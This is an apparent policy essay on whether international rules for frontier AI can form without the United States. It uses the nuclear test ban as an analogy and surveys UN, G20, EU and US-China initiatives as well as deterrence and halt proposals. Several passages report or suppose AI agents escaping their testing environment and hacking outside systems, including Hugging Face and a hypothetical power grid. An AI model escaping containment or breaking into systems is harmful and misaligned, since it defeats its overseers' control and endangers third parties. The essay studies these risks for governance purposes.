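The ban on nuclear testing is the strongest evidence that a rule can survive an American refusal. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts that the conference negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty worked by consensus and failed to agree in August 1996. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and it opened for signature that September. The United States signed at once, but in October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratifying it. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that American warheads might become unreliable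 without testing.

Russia ratified the treaty eight months later. Today 188 countries have signed it and 179 have ratified it, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and now Russia.

Even so, nuclear testing has almost stopped. Countries carried out more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, before the Senate vote. Only North Korea has tested since the vote, and its sixth and latest test was in 2017.

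American behaviour may still have mattered in this case, because the United States rejected the treaty but followed the rule, and has not tested since 1992. It also helps run the treaty's monitoring system. Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that a University of Alaska team has completed an infrasound station in Antarctica, the last one the United States had promised. The norm may owe its survival to this conduct. Other governments could also see that ending the moratorium would lead their rivals to test more.

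The American refusal did eventually harm the treaty. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the United States. But Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation in Vienna, told Kommersant that Russia still operates its 32 monitoring stations and sends their data to the organisation. Like the United States, then, Russia stays outside the treaty but observes the ban and helps to monitor it.

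The ban came under more serious pressure on 30 October 2025, when Trump said he had ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Kommersant reports that his energy secretary later said this did not mean underground nuclear explosions. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that experts expected other countries to test if the United States did, which would help them catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45, so China probably has more to learn from new ones. According to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, Russia repeated in November 2026 that it would not test unless the United States did, but its representative in Vienna thought it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing.

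The moratorium on nuclear testing appeared to be intact at the beginning of December 2026. Floyd told Kommersant in mid-November that it still existed and that he wanted to preserve it, and no nuclear test was reported in the rest of the month. An explosion in Nevada on 30 September used chemical explosives. NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, said the explosion was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests.

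The moratorium has held for large explosions, but nobody outside the countries concerned can be certain about very small ones. American officials say that China conducted a small test on 22 June 2020. Floyd's organisation recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart that day but could not determine what caused them, according to *В ОДВЗЯИ не подтвердили, что Китай испытывал ядерное оружие в 2020 году* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. The organisation's network can reliably detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb.

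Inspectors on the ground might be able to test the American accusation against China, but they cannot carry out a real inspection until the treaty is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised such an inspection in Namibia. The treaty cannot enter into force until the United States, China, Russia and six other countries ratify it, so the Senate's refusal is one of the obstacles to inspections.

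## Whether global rules for frontier AI can form without the United States

The nuclear test ban survived the Senate's refusal to ratify it partly because the United States stopped testing anyway. Other governments have no similar reassurance about frontier AI, because the White House leaves testing before release voluntary, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). They have still tried to agree on common rules, and their interest has grown quickly. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

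### What Washington has refused

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 61 countries, including China, India, France and Germany, signed a declaration on AI. The United States and Britain did not, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that regulation could hold the technology back. Britain, by contrast, found the declaration too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. The text, which the Canadian Prime Minister's Office published as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists priorities such as wider access to AI and lower environmental costs. It sets no limit on what anyone may build, so signing it would have done little to improve safety or restrict the United States.

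On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

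The panel's job is to summarise existing research in an annual report, and it cannot inspect companies or give orders to governments. AP (2026) reported that the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Two Americans sit on the panel, which has started work despite their government's objection. In September the panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It cannot make companies disclose such incidents.

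Lovelace also objected to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for two days in Geneva in July 2026. The meeting produced an 18-page summary by its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, but no commitments. The chairs of the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that open membership gives the dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder.

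On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to agree on standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI passes certain thresholds.

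Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the IAEA knows what it is counting, whereas Norway and Finland have not defined their thresholds. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is fairly easy to check but is a poor measure of what a model can do. One based on dangerous abilities, such as breaking into networks, is closer to the real concern but requires testing, which at present is usually done by the developer.

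Twenty-two leaders endorsed the appeal at its launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them and that the appeal is not binding. The Irish Times reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further and suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Like the UN convention on climate change, it would set general aims, and governments could add firm limits later.

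France then held a smaller meeting on 9 November 2026, which ended in the Paris Call for AI safety and security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the developers who signed it promised to disclose known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators and build ways to interrupt their systems. The governments that signed plan to give whistleblowers confidential channels and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. Both groups promised to publish non-sensitive evaluation results.

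Six governments (Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies signed an international declaration on AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies included OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The French announcement contained no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

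### Pax Silica and the G20

The United States has its own means of organising other countries, including Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025. Members want their supplies of chips, minerals and AI to depend less on China. The group's founding declaration and its Declaration on AI Opportunity are statements of intent, so they do not legally oblige members to test a model or report an accident. As in a supplier group, many members make something the others need, but Pax Silica exists mainly to secure those supplies for its members rather than to keep dangerous goods from others. Membership has not stopped Australia and Singapore from endorsing the Norwegian-Finnish appeal for global oversight.

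The United States also chaired the G20 in 2026. At a meeting in North Carolina in September, ministers backed an American text called the Carolina Principles. It advises governments to make rules sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators and work closely with companies when they evaluate technology. InfoCom reports that all 20 members supported it, including China and Russia. But Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* reports that the United States had announced it would not invite South Africa to any G20 meeting that year. The number of members that supported the text was therefore probably 19.

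G20 leaders were due to consider the principles near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to 1news.az's *U.S. State Department names topics of G20 leaders' summit in Miami* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes technology as one of three main subjects, alongside deregulation and energy. If the leaders adopt the principles, they will be making a political promise, as with other G20 texts. Adoption could still make a new AI institution harder to propose, because Germany, Canada and Australia would have endorsed advice against new regulators three months after asking the UN to explore something similar. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants AI to be prominent in its discussions, so the American approach may not last in the G20.

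The Carolina Principles suggest that Washington will accept a text with wide membership if it wrote the text and nobody gains authority over American companies. China's support for the same principles suggests that it can readily accept light regulation too.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States has been more willing to discuss safety with China than with the UN. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "superintelligence", its word for AI, and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. It did not say which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

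Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company lost control of an AI agent and the agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. A quick message from Washington could stop them if the company had noticed the escape and told the government, and if the Chinese officials believed the message. Before the United States can use the channel well, it therefore needs rules that require American companies to report incidents to the government.

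Trump had little interest in going further that month. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters. Bessent was more ambitious in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that officials had still not settled the details of the incident channel when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

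The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". But no written statement from the talks mentioned this, according to VOA. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

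The two halves of Bessent's description set different standards. A ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile would break a rule about "any" military decision but perhaps not one about "major" actions. It is also unclear how much a human must do. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute from a computer's list is involved in the decision but is hardly making it. In November 2024, by contrast, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account. That was also only a political statement, but other governments could at least quote it.

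In Shenzhen, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. These remarks seem to contradict each other, but they are consistent if he objects to institutions that could overrule Washington rather than to every rule. The table compares what governments are asked to do under the recent initiatives.

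| Initiative | United States | China | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | General priorities |
| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted for | An annual report |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | Wrote the text | Supported | Advice against new regulators |
| Norwegian-Finnish appeal, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | A request for testing, incident reports and a new institution |
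| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Alerts, on terms not yet settled |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Voluntary promises by companies and governments |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Announced by Bessent | Not confirmed in detail | Human involvement in military decisions |

### What China wants

China supports a role for the UN in governing AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that governments should soon form a "consensus-based global governance framework". China gives up little by taking this position, because consensus would let it block any limit it disliked. In the same speech, Fu applied China's long-standing complaint about exclusive clubs to Pax Silica, without naming it.

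Xi has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials would like to base in Shanghai. Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο» στην ισχύ των ΗΠΑ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Xi wants the organization to set rules and make AI a public good for all countries. Much of his programme aims to widen access to AI. In 2026 he urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Wider access would also spread any dangerous abilities the models have.

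China has shown no sign of accepting a slowdown. Abiri found that it resists any framework that might contain its progress. It also did not endorse the Norwegian-Finnish appeal, which calls for the sort of UN-linked institution that Chinese officials seem to welcome in speeches. China may have stayed out because the United States did, because it disliked independent testing, or because it did not want to join a European initiative. Its support for UN rules is therefore weak evidence that it would accept strict ones if Washington changed its mind.

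A vote in a General Assembly committee in November 2026 showed that even supporters of UN governance find it hard to agree. Russia had drafted a resolution to affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and support its panel and dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and lists China, India and Brazil among the supporters.

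The United States voted against the Russian draft, but its support would not have produced consensus, because Norway, Canada, Britain, Japan and the EU also voted against it. Many of the governments that want a stronger UN role in AI thus opposed a text that affirmed it. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process before governments had discussed it. Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. These objections are real, but distrust of Russia probably also played a part. Russia sees no reason for further limits on military AI, and talks on AI weapons have slipped to 2028.

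### What the EU can require by itself

The EU already has binding rules on powerful models. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must document it before selling it in Europe. If the model poses a "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce serious dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training the model took more than 10^25 calculations.

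These duties began in August 2025, although companies with older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, have experts evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based.

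How much leverage this gives the EU depends on what it asks for. Suppose an American developer earns $50 billion a year, including $7 billion in Europe, so the largest fine is $1.5 billion. If European testing rules add $200 million a year to its expenses, the company should comply. It may well then use the same tests everywhere, because running two safety systems is inconvenient. But if the EU asked it to delay its best model worldwide, and the delay would lose it $10 billion, the company would do better to leave Europe and lose $7 billion.

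AI companies can credibly threaten to leave the European market. In 2024 Meta kept new models that could process images out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A company can also release a model in Europe some months late, which hurts Europeans without slowing development elsewhere. European rules are therefore better suited to requiring testing and disclosure than to stopping development.

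The law also does not cover some of the situations that worry governments most. It excludes military systems, and it may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during testing. The Commission can demand access and fine a company that refuses, but it cannot search a laboratory in California or Shanghai. It has even less power over a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights and sells little in Europe, because fining the developer would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

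Washington may also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. European governments that rely on the United States for chips and defence have to weigh that risk before they impose a large fine. A strict law might therefore have little effect on the richest developers.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, thinks enforcement is a better use of time than a new treaty. A global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, he argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the American government to apply their existing laws, including laws against hacking, and to make developers liable for the harm they cause. Like a treaty, the American half of his proposal needs Washington,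 but the EU can do its half now, even while negotiating.

Other governments can add to this pressure. Britain and Japan have public institutes that evaluate advanced models, and both offered their expertise at the November meeting in Paris. If Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia all accepted the same tests, a company would face one set of requirements in several large markets, and leaving them all would be much more expensive than leaving one. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, pointed out that countries might still choose different ways of supervising models. They could recognise one another's test results without agreeing on anything else.

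### Deterrence by sabotage

None of these measures would stop the United States or China from racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Two proposals from 2025 address that race. The first, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

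They reason that a state that got superintelligence first might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone, so its rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. The rivals could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its software or disable its chips. If that failed, they could openly attack its data centres or power stations, first by hacking and finally with missiles. Because each state knows that others can do this, none would gain much from racing ahead.

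Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already close to this situation and should make it more stable. They suggest that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and make projects easier for rivals to observe. Alongside deterrence, they recommend keeping AI from terrorists and staying competitive in chips.

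None of this requires a treaty, so American dislike of global governance would not prevent it. But it does depend on rivals noticing a project in time and being able to stop it. Suppose a government would gain 10 units from getting superintelligence first and lose 4 if saboteurs wrecked its project. It has an incentive to try unless the chance of being stopped exceeds about 71%. Rivals can see a large data centre from space, but they cannot see whether its chips are serving customers or training something new, and a better algorithm is harder to detect than a data centre.

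Sabotage could also fail in the ways that attacks on nuclear programmes have, and copies of a model can survive the loss of a data centre. The unilateralist's curse applies because several states could each mount a cyberattack, and the most alarmed would decide for everyone. A leading data centre, unlike a secret nuclear plant, may serve hospitals, banks and millions of other users, so attacking one would do immediate harm even if the suspicion were correct.

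### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The second proposal relies on a bargain instead of a threat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. The paper proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop its members from training models with more than 10^24 calculations. This limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so it would rule out training runs as large as those behind today's leading models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need monitoring. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

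The coalition would enforce the limit by tracking chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to put it in a facility where inspectors would monitor how the chips were used. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing, by contrast, starts at about 750 H100s. Members would also ban research that made superintelligence easier to build or the limits easier to evade. Governments would use their own intelligence agencies to detect cheating, and would protect whistleblowers. Countries that stayed out could lose access to chips.

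This goes further than any arms control treaty so far, because it would restrict ordinary commercial research as well as weapons. It might also need constant tightening. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after five years a training run at the limit could achieve what takes 32 times as much computing power today. Scher and colleagues admit that such advances could weaken the agreement and governments do not yet have the political will for it. Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and a halt to frontier training might well do that.

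The two proposals have more in common than they seem to. Scher and colleagues would allow their coalition to use sabotage and even force as a last resort against a dangerous project, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to talk and to make their projects easier to observe. Both proposals need good information about what rivals are building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rely on spies for it, and a mistake could start a war. Scher and colleagues would get much of it from inspectors, whose mistakes could let a cheater get ahead. Iran refused to admit inspectors while it feared another attack, which suggests that relying on sabotage now would make inspections harder to negotiate later.

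The case for an agreement is stronger if nobody can control superintelligence, because winning the race would then be almost as dangerous as losing it. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humans staying in control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are. Governments that share his view have less reason to race. Bessent evidently disagrees, or does not think this is reason enough to stop racing, since he said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States "must stay ahead".

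### How much the American refusal explains

American policy changed sharply in 2025, which allows a rough comparison of the periods before and after. Under Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024, and signed the Council of Europe's AI convention that September. Governments still produced no binding limit on frontier models. The comparison is not quite fair, because two years is a short time for a treaty and AI agents had not yet begun to break into other organisations' computers. But it suggests that a more supportive American government would not have been enough to produce such a limit.

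Other countries still acted together after the United States refused. The UN panel and dialogue exist although Washington objected to them. The 22 leaders who endorsed the Norwegian-Finnish appeal could have negotiated a treaty among themselves, but they asked UN members only to "explore" an institution. They may have thought a treaty pointless without the two countries that lead the field. They also have their own AI industries to encourage. Canada's government announced a $1.6 billion investment in the AI company Cohere at about the time it signed the Paris Call, and it has suggested that it does not expect to lead the international effort.

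The American refusal matters most for rules on testing and incident reporting. These rules need relatively little trust between rivals because each government can supervise its own companies. The EU already requires both from the developers of the most powerful models, China requires security assessments, and some leading American companies have promised to admit outside evaluators. Weak verification is therefore not a good reason to have no common rule. Rivalry is an obstacle because reporting an accident can reveal a weakness, but the United States and China have agreed in principle to exchange alerts. If Washington proposed a binding minimum, many governments would probably accept it, though nobody has tested whether China would.

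Limits on training would be harder to agree on. China has given little reason to think it would accept a cap, and neither China nor the United States could yet be confident of catching the other if it cheated. A cap would also require a change in American policy, because one that left out most of the leading developers would achieve little. But rivalry and weak verification would remain after such a change, and they would probably have prevented a cap even if the United States had signed every text in the table.

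Other countries can therefore form global rules for studying AI, discussing it or selling it in their markets without the United States. But they cannot limit what American companies build at home for American customers. Washington could reduce the other obstacles to a stricter agreement without committing itself to one. It could put the incident channel in writing, pay for research on verifying how chips are used, and invite China to test the methods in both countries. If China refused, it would be much harder to blame the United States for the lack of limits.
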